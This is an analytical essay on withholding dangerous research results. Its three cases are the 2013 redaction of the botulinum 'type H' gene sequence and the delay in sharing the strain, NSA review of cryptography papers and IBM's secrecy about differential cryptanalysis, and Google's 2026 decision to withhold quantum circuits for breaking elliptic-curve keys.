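To identify a botulinum toxin, a laboratory gives mice the sample with an antitoxin against one known type. If the mice live, the antitoxin matches the toxin. If they die, the laboratory tries another antitoxin. According to the 2023 review *Navigating the Complexities Involving the Identification of Botulinum Neurotoxins*, the test takes one to four days and its results vary a good deal. Traditionally, a botulinum toxin is defined as a new type if none of the seven antitoxins neutralizes it.

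The California strain was awkward to test because it made two toxins, type B and a second one. A mouse protected against only one could die of the other. The team tried single antitoxins and combinations, then a US Army product that covered all seven types. None neutralized the second toxin. An antitoxin the team raised in rabbits did protect mice from the strain, but CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reported that it was fairly weak.

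These were reasonable grounds for alarm, but the evidence was indirect. A failed neutralization test shows only that the antitoxins used, at the doses given, did not save the mice tested. It cannot show that a stronger antitoxin would also fail, or explain the failure.

Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxins for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, raised several other possibilities in a letter to the journal, *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H* (Johnson, 2014). He pointed out that it is extremely difficult to separate the lethal effects of a plentiful toxin from those of a scarce one in the same sample. He could not tell whether the team had checked that its antitoxins worked, or whether some other substance in the bacterial culture had killed the mice.

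Johnson also thought the published data already suggested an answer. He read the mouse results as showing that antitoxins against A, B and F together protected the mice, which would make the toxin mainly a hybrid of A and F. Biologists already knew of hybrids of types C and D that neither the C nor the D antitoxin neutralizes alone in the standard test. In the gene paper, Dover and colleagues had reported a similar clue, that part of the toxin resembled the region type A uses to bind to nerve cells. They did not conclude from this that type A antitoxin would work, and their colleagues' mouse tests had suggested that it would not.

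### Who reviewed the decision

Arnon proposed leaving out the sequence. The journal normally requires authors to deposit gene sequences in a public database, but its editors waived the rule on the understanding that the sequence would be released once there was a working antitoxin. The deputy editor, David Hooper, told CIDRAP that it would not be withheld forever.

In an editorial, Hooper and the journal's editor, Martin Hirsch, wrote that the authors had consulted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and others, and had "received approval" to publish but withhold the sequences until countermeasures existed. Hooper said in Scientific American's *Researchers Keep Mum on Botulism Discovery* that the editors would have been uncomfortable with the plan without the agencies' views.

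There had been no such approval. In May 2014 the journal published a correction by George Korch of the Department of Health and Human Services, *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (Korch, 2014). Korch wrote that federal officials had not seen the manuscripts and had no authority to approve them, and that they had neither recommended withholding the sequence nor set conditions on publication. He had written to Arnon in January 2013 to support publication of the findings, which may be where the idea of an approval came from.

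The California department had also told reporters that federal agencies wanted the sequence withheld. It retracted this in April 2014 in a statement to NPR for *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014), an investigation that drew on emails obtained under California's public records law. The emails show that Arnon had tried to correct the record in December 2013, when he told the journal's editors that a newspaper quotation attributing such a recommendation to the government was "bogus" and asked them to tell anyone who enquired.

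Only the authors, the editors and the journal's outside reviewers therefore reviewed the redaction. The federal biosecurity board that had handled the H5N1 papers took no part. One reviewer opposed the redaction because they thought the paper had little value for medicine or biodefence without the sequence. The reviewer also thought that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky, and so advised the authors to wait a year or two and publish everything once countermeasures existed.

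Ron Fouchier, whose own H5N1 paper had caused such trouble, gave much the same advice in public and added that other laboratories could not use the redacted papers to recognise the strain. Gilberto Chavez of the California department said that even partial publication would help with diagnosis and treatment and would speed work on an antitoxin. Fouchier seems to have been right about diagnosis. Andreas Rummel, a botulinum researcher at Hannover Medical School, told NPR that even part of the sequence would have improved tests worldwide. But if the authors had published nothing while they waited, Rummel and Johnson might not have known there was a claim to check.

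David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who sat on the biosecurity board and had opposed full publication of the H5N1 work, wrote the fullest defence of the redaction. He reported that the authors believed the sequence posed "an immediate and unusually serious risk to society". He argued that scientists needed an option between unrestricted publication and formal classification, and that classification could hinder work on countermeasures. He also warned that such data would eventually get out, and that casual or frequent redaction would endanger research.

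Relman was also one of the six biosecurity experts who wrote *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2013), an editorial praising the authors and the journal. The six thought the secrecy would be temporary because a specific antitoxin would probably be feasible fairly soon. They knew of no earlier redaction in the life sciences on security grounds, and of no formal review under the export rules that had helped to defeat redaction in 2012. They also asked how responsible scientists would get the data to confirm the work and make an antidote, which the authors and the journal had apparently not settled.

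The defence rested on two claims. Tests in mice supported the claim that the toxin was untreatable, but only argument supported the claim that its sequence would give someone a usable weapon. Rummel doubted the second claim on technical grounds. Leonard Smith, of the US Army's infectious disease institute, said he didn't know whether Arnon's fears were warranted.

Arnon took the risk seriously. He told the editors that his team had deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off computer hard drives. He worried that anyone could request the sequence under the state's public records law, and he encouraged the editors to write in support of withholding it in case the question came up.

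### The wait for the strain

The papers omitted the sequence, which kept it from the public. Arnon separately decided not to share the live strain with other laboratories, including the government's own. Those laboratories could have used the strain to test antitoxins and work out the sequence themselves, but with neither the strain nor the sequence, they could do almost nothing.

| Date | Event |
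|---|---|
| 2011 | The CDC first asks California for the strain |
| 29 May 2012 | Arnon meets federal agencies, and officials ask for the strain |
| May 2013 | The California team submits its papers |
| 7 October 2013 | The papers appear online without the sequence |
| January 2014 | The CDC receives the strain |
| 11 December 2014 | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientists publish the sequence |
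| 10 June 2015 | The CDC and the University of Wisconsin publish their neutralization results |

The CDC therefore waited at least two years after its first request, and about 20 months after the May 2012 meeting. Officials wanted to find out whether stockpiled antitoxins and experimental vaccines would work. In September 2012 Michael Kurilla, who ran biodefence research at the National Institutes of Health, wrote to Arnon that he had run out of ways to engage constructively. If the letters simply continued, he would "declare defeat" on what might be a serious gap in the country's defences.

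Researchers outside government had no more success. Johnson asked for the strain or the sequence and got neither. Rummel asked repeatedly for the sequence and says Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. The journal's editors later said they had never meant to keep the information from reputable scientists and had expected the strain and data to be shared, but they do not seem to have made sharing a condition of publication. Much of this account comes from people whose requests Arnon turned down or left unanswered, and the California department did not answer NPR's detailed questions about it.

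Once the CDC had the strain, its scientists and a Wisconsin group that included Johnson tested antitoxins in mice and cultured nerve cells. A combination of type A and type B antitoxins completely blocked the strain's toxicity, as CIDRAP reported. So did BAT, a product that covers all seven types. Combinations that did not include both A and B failed. This would be expected if the type B antitoxin neutralized the ordinary toxin and the type A antitoxin neutralized the new one.

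Robert Tauxe of the CDC explained the result in NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* by comparing the toxin to the scissors on a Swiss Army knife. One part of the protein cuts another protein in the nerve cell, and a larger part serves as the handle. The new toxin cut like type F but had a handle very similar to type A's. The immune system recognises botulinum toxin mainly by the handle, so antibodies against type A could disable the hybrid.

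Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, guessed that the same kinds of antitoxin had failed for the California team because the older military antitoxin it used was less potent than BAT. The 2018 review *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* makes her guess more plausible. It reports that existing antitoxins neutralize the hybrid, but much less efficiently than they neutralize standard toxins. A weak antitoxin could therefore have failed where a strong one succeeded, without either laboratory having made a mistake.

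Harvard Medical School's *Uncovering Toxin X* calls type H a "false alarm", which is a fair description of the claim that nothing could treat it. The hybrid is still a dangerous botulinum toxin, but publishing its sequence became much less risky once researchers found that an existing antitoxin worked against it.

Even the release was hard for outsiders to judge, because the FDA scientists published the sequence knowing of preliminary CDC results that the CDC group did not publish for another six months. In the meantime, many botulinum researchers were still wondering how two laboratories could disagree so completely, according to AMICOR's *As new botulism threat implodes, more questions* (2015), a repost of the opening of a *Science* news story.

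### Whether the delay was cheap

Withholding the sequence was the most defensible part of Arnon's caution. In October 2013 the only neutralization tests anyone had done suggested that the toxin was untreatable, and nobody could have recalled the sequence after publishing it. Keeping it from the public for a year or two reduced diagnostic ability somewhat and prevented independent analysis of the gene, but there was no outbreak to fight. Paul Keim, one of the six experts who had praised the redaction in 2013, still thought in June 2015 that the journal had found an effective solution by publishing the warning without the sequence.

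The same argument is weak when applied to the strain. The California department later defended its caution by saying that there had been no immediate threat. But if the toxin really was untreatable, the country had no proven defence against it, and every month before the CDC could start testing delayed the search for one. The more seriously one takes the first evidence, the more harmful that delay looks. If one doubts the evidence, a quick check was the obvious way to settle the matter.

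Giving the CDC the strain would not have revealed anything to the public either, and the United States already had rules for transferring dangerous bacteria between registered laboratories. Keim noted that vetted researchers eventually received the strain under these rules, and he thought they could have received it sooner, perhaps before the papers came out. Sharing it earlier would have been the kind of private check that the rough test above favours.

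Keim also objected to withholding the sequence from everyone. He thought the California team could have shared it confidentially under material transfer agreements, the contracts laboratories use to exchange samples. Instead, other scientists had to work out the sequence again from the strain. For future cases, he suggested giving such data to a third party with no stake in the research, or setting a date by which it must be released.

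He also wrote that it is unethical to impede competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives. Smith, who described himself as a friend of Arnon's, explained the refusals more sympathetically, saying that Arnon did not want to release information that could harm the United States.

Some of the criticism relies on hindsight. Nobody knew in 2013 that an existing antitoxin would work, and Tauxe still described this as an open question in April 2014, three months after the CDC received the strain. Johnson's doubts about the data were reasonable, but he could not have justified releasing the sequence just by arguing that the toxin was probably a hybrid, because that did not establish that it could be treated. The case for sharing the strain does not rely on hindsight, because federal officials had been asking for it since 2011 so that they could test existing antitoxins against it.

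The editors would release the sequence only once there was a working antitoxin, but this condition made an antitoxin harder to develop. Chavez had said that the work would need many partners, and those partners could do little without the strain or the sequence. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* makes this criticism, noting that the restrictions severely limited how many groups could work on countermeasures. It also argues that the worst plausible outcome was a new terror weapon rather than a global catastrophe, and for that reason favours at least limited disclosure.

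The dates allow a rough estimate of the delay. The CDC received the strain in January 2014, and the sequence was public eleven months later. If Arnon had sent the strain just after the May 2012 meeting, and the work had taken as long with an antitoxin as good as BAT, the answer would have arrived around May 2013, when the California team submitted its papers.

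## Government review of cryptography papers, 1977–1994

In the late 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA) warned American cryptographers that publishing their results could do serious damage, but it would not show them the evidence. The NSA was well placed to judge the danger because it intercepts and decodes foreign communications and protects American ones. It also had an interest in keeping other people out of its field.

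### Why public-key cryptography worried the NSA

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which somebody had to deliver safely. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a method that avoids this, called *public-key cryptography*. Each person has a public key that anyone can look up and a private key that they never share, so strangers can write to each other securely without first sharing a secret key. The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) produced a practical version, known as RSA after their initials.

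According to *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), an internal NSA history since declassified, government cryptologists had discovered the RSA method about five years earlier and still regarded it as secret. Britain revealed in 1997 that Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at its signals agency, had found the method in 1973, about four years before it was rediscovered. The NSA had reviewed Rivest's application for the government grant that paid for the work, but "did not spot the threat" because the wording was so general.

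The NSA had two main fears, which the House Committee on Government Operations set out in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Foreign governments might learn from open research that their codes were breakable, and adopt better ones. Academics might also publish principles similar to those in American code systems, which would help foreign powers attack those systems. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, explains that the second fear was hard to dismiss because code equipment stays in service for decades. Some machines in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was working on equipment that had to last through 2030.

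Both fears were plausible, but the public saw only arguments for them. The evidence would have been a list of foreign codes the NSA could read and sources it had lost, and publishing it would have caused the same harm. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in July 1977, told a House subcommittee in March 1980 that there were "documented instances" of publication leading to the loss of vital information. He could not share them, but he suggested asking the House intelligence committee, which had seen them and could pass on its conclusions without the details.

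This form of tiered access was better than nothing, but the intelligence committee's members were politicians who depended on the NSA to explain the documents. Inman also said that his staff worried less about current academic work than about where the same researchers might take it in ten years, so even a sceptic with full clearance would have been judging a forecast.

### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to the organization, which had published Diffie and Hellman's paper. He warned that publishing and presenting work on cryptography could break the laws on exporting weapons. He gave only his home address, but *Science* magazine soon discovered that he worked for the NSA.

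Hellman and two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium at Cornell University. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine, Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyer, who concluded that publication was legal but might still lead to prosecution. Hellman recalled the lawyer adding that if Hellman lost, Stanford could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. The lawyer advised against letting the students speak, because the university would find it harder to justify paying their legal costs. On 10 October, Hellman gave the talks while Merkle and Pohlig stood beside him on stage. The government took no action.

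A Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. Johnson agrees, but also shows that the NSA was then considering whether to use the export rules to stop publication, and that Meyer had been pushing the idea inside the agency. In May 1978 the Justice Department concluded that the rules were unconstitutional where they required prior approval to disclose privately developed cryptographic ideas. That opinion did not become public until a House hearing in February 1980, so for almost two years researchers did not know how weak the legal threat was.

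Hellman had tried to avoid the conflict by asking NSA staff which areas of cryptography he should stay away from, but they would not tell him. A list of forbidden topics would have revealed what the agency cared about. Asking outsiders to withhold results voluntarily generally raises this difficulty, because people who want to cooperate need to know roughly what the danger is.

### Two secrecy orders

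The government had firmer legal powers over patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office had to order an invention kept secret if the head of a defence agency gave the opinion that disclosure would harm national security.

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, through an affiliated foundation, applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep its principles secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. According to Wallerstein, the order came with no reason, end date or instructions for appealing. The government withdrew it in June 1978 after protests and press coverage. Inman called the order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, because the material had already appeared in the open literature.

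A group of Seattle inventors led by Carl Nicolai received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler they planned to sell. Inman approved that order himself. His staff were divided, according to a second declassified NSA history that a reader quoted in the comments on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). Neither the research directorate nor the one that protected American communications thought the scrambler should be classified. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, wrote that so many similar systems were public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The directorate that collected intelligence wanted secrecy. Inman decided that in uncertain cases the agency should "err on the side of national security".

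That standard required very little evidence and effectively gave each directorate a veto. It also left the judgement to the people who would lose most from disclosure and gain least from better commercial security. The government lifted the Nicolai order in October 1978.

Inman then made it somewhat harder for the NSA to seek a secrecy order. He told the House subcommittee that a board of the agency's most senior staff now had to agree first. The NSA had also cancelled 62 orders in one recent year, leaving seven, six of which covered inventions more than 40 years old. He still thought the criticism over Davida was unfair, because an inventor who seeks a patent wants to profit from an idea, and Davida could have published freely in a journal. But the orders could therefore achieve little, since they applied only to people who sought a patent, and anyone else with the same idea could publish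 it.

### Inman's public case for restraint

The NSA's senior staff gave Inman the options of doing nothing, seeking a new law or asking for voluntary cooperation. The group responsible for many Third World targets favoured doing nothing, because any public discussion would make other countries think about their codes and perhaps buy better ones. The agency thus explicitly considered the risk of drawing attention to the subject, but Inman decided that it was too late for silence.

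Inman tried legislation first. The NSA's lawyers drafted a bill creating a board that could restrict sensitive cryptologic material for up to five years. Violations would carry prison terms of up to five years. Johnson calls the bill "basically dead on arrival". Inman also became the first NSA director to argue in public, giving an interview to *Science* in October 1978 and a speech to a military communications association in January 1979.

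In the speech Inman pointed out that the NSA would not intercept signals if it never broke codes. He said talented academics working on the same problems would probably repeat some of its successes, and if they published their solutions, foreign targets would improve their codes. He did not want to halt outside research, which he thought could benefit public and private interests. He said any restriction inside the United States should cover only a small core of information likely to have a discernible effect on security. He also thought the government should have to prove its case to a judge, perhaps in a special secure court, and compensate anyone who lost money.

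These safeguards were better than those in the patent law. A judge could have seen the classified evidence, although mostly government witnesses would have interpreted it. Congress never set up such a system, and researchers got a committee instead.

### The study group and its plan

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group with funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF). The group first met on 31 March 1980. Its nine members included Davida, NSA general counsel Daniel Schwartz, university administrators and representatives of the main mathematics, computing and engineering societies. Werner Baum, who had been Davida's chancellor during the patent dispute, chaired the group.

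The members neither sought nor received security clearances. They took as a working hypothesis that some restraint was needed. The House Committee on Government Operations criticized them for accepting "on faith" that open cryptography posed "unnameable threats". As late as mid-September 1980, the public members had not received the Justice Department's opinion on the export rules.

Their ignorance did affect the plan. The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because it could not assess how much secrecy was needed. It recommended a voluntary trial in 1981, which Wallerstein describes:

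- The NSA would consult the technical societies and announce which research areas it wanted to see.
- An author would send a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as submitting it to a journal.
- The NSA would return it promptly, with any requested changes, cuts or delays, and explain them "to the extent feasible".
- An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
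- Neither the author nor the journal had to take part or follow the advice.

An author could therefore contest any NSA request, but perhaps without knowing the reason for it. The main protection was that authors could publish anyway. That freedom left the arrangement open to the unilateralist's curse, but it also meant the NSA had to be reasonable if it wanted to keep receiving manuscripts.

Davida alone voted against the plan, and he wrote a minority report opposing any restraints. He thought that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary. The first objection is a better argument that review would be burdensome than that publication was safe. Davida had told Congress that microprocessors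 made it trivial to turn a theoretical procedure into an encryption machine. If so, reviewers would have to cover much of computer science, but an adversary could also use the theory more easily. His prediction about compulsory review was wrong.

### What the reviewers changed

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It thought two had implications for national security, and Wallerstein reports that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. *Regulating Contested Reality*, in Technology's Stories, puts the number of papers by 1982 at 25 and also reports no mishaps. Johnson says that over the whole period reviewers asked for "very few changes", most of them easy to make. In one case the NSA helped lift a secrecy order on a patent application by Shamir, who thanked the agency.

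Cryptographers were then publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, so the 46 submitted in about a year were a substantial share. Two of them, about 4%, were problem papers, which suggests that most open research was harmless even by the NSA's standards. But submission was voluntary, and someone with a very alarming result might not have submitted it. The NSA also worried that a "blockbuster" paper could be published despite the review, especially because journals were considering manuscripts at the same time.

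The NSA could also influence research through grants. In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his grant proposal because the NSA wanted to fund them itself. Adleman refused, fearing that the NSA might classify his results. The NSF gave him the grant that December, on the condition that he report any results that might need classification and delay publishing them for up to 60 days during a review. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant and negotiated a milder version. It considered the clause unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

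Voluntary review lasted about a decade. Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. A system that relied on a few dozen researchers who mostly knew each other could not easily cover a worldwide industry. The NSA was still making voluntary requests in 2026, but by then to AI companies.

### The Corson report

A National Academies panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, considered the wider question of scientific openness. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), appeared when officials feared that the Soviet Union was gaining military technology from American universities. Unlike the cryptography group, the panel received intelligence briefings. It found that the loss of technology was serious but that open scientific communication accounted for very little of it.

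The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it met all of these conditions. The technology had to be moving quickly from basic science to use, with direct military applications or closely related production methods. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term. The United States had to be the only source, unless the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls. The last condition concerns rediscovery, which Inman largely left out when he described a choice between national security and academic freedom.

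The panel also recommended limits on using contract clauses to control scientific information, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). In 1985 President Reagan issued a directive to keep the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and to use classification where security required control.

In an appendix to the Corson report, Wallerstein described the cryptography experiment and warned against copying it carelessly. Cryptography was a tiny field, and one government agency, the NSA, both understood the papers and used the subject every day. Other fields had many more papers and no equivalent reviewer. The H5N1 dispute thirty years later supports his warning, because no agency then had the NSA's combination of expertise and established contact with authors.

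### IBM's silence about differential cryptanalysis

The most consequential result that cryptographers withheld in these years was *differential cryptanalysis*, a powerful general attack on ciphers, and it never went through voluntary review. IBM's team found it in the early 1970s while designing the cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for protecting unclassified data. The attack threatened many ciphers of the same broad kind, but the team knew of it by 1974 and designed DES to resist it.

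After talks with the NSA, IBM kept both the attack and the reasons for its design secret. Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and Its Strength Against Attacks* (1994) that publishing the design reasons would have revealed the attack, which other countries could have used to catch up with the United States in cryptography. IBM had good evidence that the attack worked, but it was still debatable whether publication would damage American intelligence, and no outside body reviewed the decision.

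Secrecy made DES look worse than it was. Outsiders knew that the NSA had been involved in the design, particularly of the substitution tables, but nobody would tell them how the designers had chosen those tables. Some suspected the agency of building in a secret weakness so that it could read messages. According to Johnson, the NSA had helped IBM strengthen the tables. The Senate's intelligence committee also cleared the agency of tampering, but it relied on a classified study, so critics had little new to examine.

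The critics were right to be suspicious about the length of the DES key. The NSA had pressed IBM to cut it from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the 56-bit key was 256 times easier to find by search than IBM's original and 256 times harder than the NSA's proposal. Diffie and Hellman had argued publicly that 56 bits was too few. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

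Eli Biham and Shamir, working in Israel, rediscovered differential cryptanalysis and presented it in 1990. Their early attacks succeeded against weakened versions of DES. By 1992 they could attack the full cipher with about 2^47 chosen messages, whereas trying keys one by one takes an average of 2^55 guesses. This was a theoretical advance but hardly a practical threat, since an attacker would need to get the victim to encrypt roughly a million gigabytes of chosen data. They also found that many small changes to the tables made DES much weaker. The designers had evidently known about the technique, as Coppersmith's paper confirmed.

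### What the silence protected, and what it cost

The secret lasted about 16 years, four times as long as the RSA method was kept secret. The silence may have been very valuable if the NSA was reading foreign ciphers that were vulnerable to the technique. No public record identifies a foreign cipher that the NSA broke this way, so nobody outside the intelligence agencies can tell. DES users lost little from the secrecy, since IBM had already protected them against the attack.

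In 1987 the Japanese telephone company NTT published a fast cipher called FEAL, which Biham and Shamir later broke easily with differential cryptanalysis. If IBM had published the attack, NTT's designers could have tested FEAL against it. Withholding the attack helped American intelligence because other people's ciphers stayed weak, but those people included ordinary companies as well as hostile governments. IBM and the NSA did not privately warn those companies.

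The silence probably also slowed the open study of ciphers. Three years after Biham and Shamir's first paper, Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi published another general attack, linear cryptanalysis, against which DES had no special protection. The timing suggests that the field moved quickly once it had Biham and Shamir's technique, though cryptography was also growing for other reasons. If IBM and the NSA had missed linear cryptanalysis, as the design of DES suggests, they could have benefited from outside research.

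The harm the NSA feared from open cryptography arrived much more slowly than the agency expected. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs in 2014 that foreign users had taken up the new methods slowly, and that the consequences for national security were less dramatic than he had feared. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he said. Hellman added that people who did use strong encryption often made mistakes that let intelligence agencies read their messages. Inman's account deserves some weight because it goes against the case he made in office, but it is one official's recollection, and most of the evidence remains secret.

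Inman also said that, in hindsight, he would have asked how quickly researchers could make their systems available to protect companies. He was thinking of the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter jet. Hellman had made this argument in 1977, when he wrote to Stanford's lawyer that poor commercial cryptography was itself a threat to national security. By the late 1990s the NSA supported looser export controls on cryptography, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015).

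Demand for strong encryption eventually grew, and in the 2010s messaging services adopted it for huge numbers of ordinary users. Investigators in many countries complained that they could no longer read messages they had a warrant to see. This was a version of the harm the NSA had predicted, though it came more than thirty years later, alongside much better protection for banking, commerce and private life. Technology's Stories notes that the study group never discussed the needs of domestic police.

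## Google's unpublished quantum circuits, 2026

In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer break RSA, one of the public-key methods that had alarmed the NSA in the 1970s. The algorithm would also break *elliptic-curve cryptography*, a newer public-key method with much shorter keys, which now protects web traffic, private messages, electronic passports and most cryptocurrencies. No existing quantum computer is big or reliable enough to carry out the attack. In March 2026 Google nevertheless withheld the design of a more efficient version, and published a zero-knowledge proof that it had one.

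Quantum computers calculate with *qubits*, which use quantum mechanics to solve a few kinds of problem far faster than ordinary bits can. Existing machines typically have a few hundred qubits, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* (2026), and make too many errors to run for long. In a cryptographers' email thread started by Simon (2026), *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, the consultant Marin Ivezic pointed out that the longest reliable calculation so far ran to about 10,000 operations, whereas breaking a standard RSA key would take 6.5 billion. When a company announced that a researcher in a competition had used a public quantum computer to break a 15-bit elliptic-curve key, far shorter than Bitcoin's 256-bit keys, Craig Gidney, a quantum computing researcher at Google, complained that the organisers had not checked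 that the method failed when it should.

The mathematics of the threat was settled, but a quantum computer capable of the attack was still hypothetical. *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reported a 2025 survey that put the chance of a dangerous quantum computer within ten years at 39%. The usual defence is to replace vulnerable systems with *post-quantum cryptography*, methods designed to resist quantum computers, before anyone builds a dangerous one.

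### The estimates

On 31 March Google announced new estimates of the computing resources needed to break the elliptic curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), the paper containing the estimates, described two versions of the attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 and 70 million. A *logical qubit* is a reliable qubit whose information is spread over hundreds of error-prone *physical qubits*. A *Toffoli gate* is a resource-intensive elementary operation, and the number of them largely determines how long the attack takes.

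Babbush and colleagues estimated that either version would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits on a machine made of superconducting circuits. They assumed one error per thousand operations, which Google has achieved on much smaller chips. The attack would take about 18 or 23 minutes, depending on the version, or roughly half that if the attacker did the first part of the calculation before seeing the victim's key. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might be able to steal a payment before it is recorded.

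Google called this a roughly 20-fold cut in physical qubits. The earlier estimate, from 2023, was about 9 million qubits for a machine that computes with light, so the two figures are for different kinds of hardware. The withheld designs account for only part of the cut. They need about half as many logical qubits as the 2023 version and less than half as many Toffoli gates. Much of the rest of the cut seems to have come from more compact ways of storing logical qubits, which other papers had already described.

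### What the proof guaranteed

Google withheld its *circuits*, the exact sequences of operations that a quantum computer would carry out. Its proof covered the most computationally demanding step, which the full attack repeats 28 times. Google wrote a program that tests a circuit for this step on 9,024 random-looking inputs and counts the qubits and gates it uses. It then ran the program on its secret circuits inside software that generates a zero-knowledge proof of the run. Anyone can check the proof to confirm that Google has circuits that passed every test within the stated limits on qubits and gates. Google also published a hash commitment to each circuit, so readers could recognise the circuits if it ever released them.

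The test inputs are computed from the circuit itself, so Google could not simply choose easy ones. It could still have made trivial changes to a faulty circuit, each producing new inputs, until the circuit passed. This would not have worked for a circuit that gives wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs, because its chance of passing on each attempt is at most 0.99^9,024, or about 1 in 2^130.

An attacker could tolerate a 1% error rate in each of the 28 repetitions. If the errors were independent, a run would still succeed about 75% of the time (0.99^28), and the attacker could repeat failed runs. *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, by the security consultancy Symbolic Software, objects that Google did not fully explain how errors build up over the whole attack. This criticism of Google's paper is fair, but it probably changes the estimates very little.

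The proof did not cover the rest of the attack, for which Google relied on published methods. It also could not show that anyone can build a machine with half a million qubits and keep its error rate that low. Outsiders could not check the design for flaws or improve it. Symbolic Software called the paper "a strong signal that is not yet conclusive evidence". Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that the proof itself relies on elliptic curves, so someone with a large quantum computer could forge it.

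### Why Google withheld the circuits

Google's researchers had previously published such work in full, including their circuits for attacking RSA. Babbush and colleagues argued that the growing risk of misuse now justified withholding the circuits. They compared this to coordinated disclosure of software flaws, where embargoes usually last a few months but often longer if a flaw is hard to fix. Elliptic-curve cryptography is very hard to replace because so many systems use it.

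They still wanted to publish their estimates of the resources an attack would need, because people who think an attack is further off than it is may delay preparing for it. But cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence, and an unsupported claim that they are vulnerable could damage them even without an attack. The proof was meant to make the estimates credible. In its announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026), Google said it had "engaged with the U.S. government", but did not name the agencies or say what they had advised. It urged other research teams to follow its example.

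The announcement gave no date or event at which Google would release the circuits, and it's hard to think of a suitable one. Most owners of cryptocurrency could eventually move their coins to post-quantum systems. But about 1.7 million bitcoins are held at an old type of address that exposes the public key. Nobody can move coins whose private keys are lost, so an embargo that lasted until every coin was safe might never end.

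Gidney, who found the more efficient method, later gave a more candid account in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026). He wrote that he had made the discovery about a year earlier and had expected to publish it as usual, but for the first time met objections. He thought a dangerous quantum computer was unlikely to arrive within years, but he put the chance above 10%. If one arrived that soon, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not have replaced their cryptography in time, and publishing the details might help attackers more than defenders. The zero-knowledge proof was a compromise, and Gidney admitted he was easy to persuade, partly because he had always wanted to publish one.

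He did not say who had objected, and neither account mentions an independent body reviewing the decision. He also wrote that the team had not expected the secret to last the year. Google's announcement left this out, although it matters greatly to whether withholding the circuits could protect anyone.

From the start, other experts had doubts about withholding. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, suspected in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that other groups would soon find a smaller circuit now that they knew one existed. He had thought of the physicists who kept quiet about fission in 1940, but the security experts he most respected rejected the comparison and told him decades of experience favoured publishing. In the thread Simon had started, Jeffrey Burdges saw no case for withholding at all, since a well-funded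 attacker could hire people to reproduce the result.

### The forged proof

About two weeks after the announcement, Google's original checking software accepted a forged proof as genuine. A researcher at the security company Trail of Bits presented the forgery in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*. It was for a circuit that supposedly used 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which beat both of Google's circuits on every measure.

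The researcher, Keegan Ryan, had exploited bugs in the program that tested the circuits and counted their gates, rather than finding a better circuit. Google fixed the bugs, and Babbush and colleagues issued a revised paper on 15 April with a note about the fix. The paper's scientific claims were unaffected, because the bugs made cheating possible but gave no reason to think that Google had cheated.

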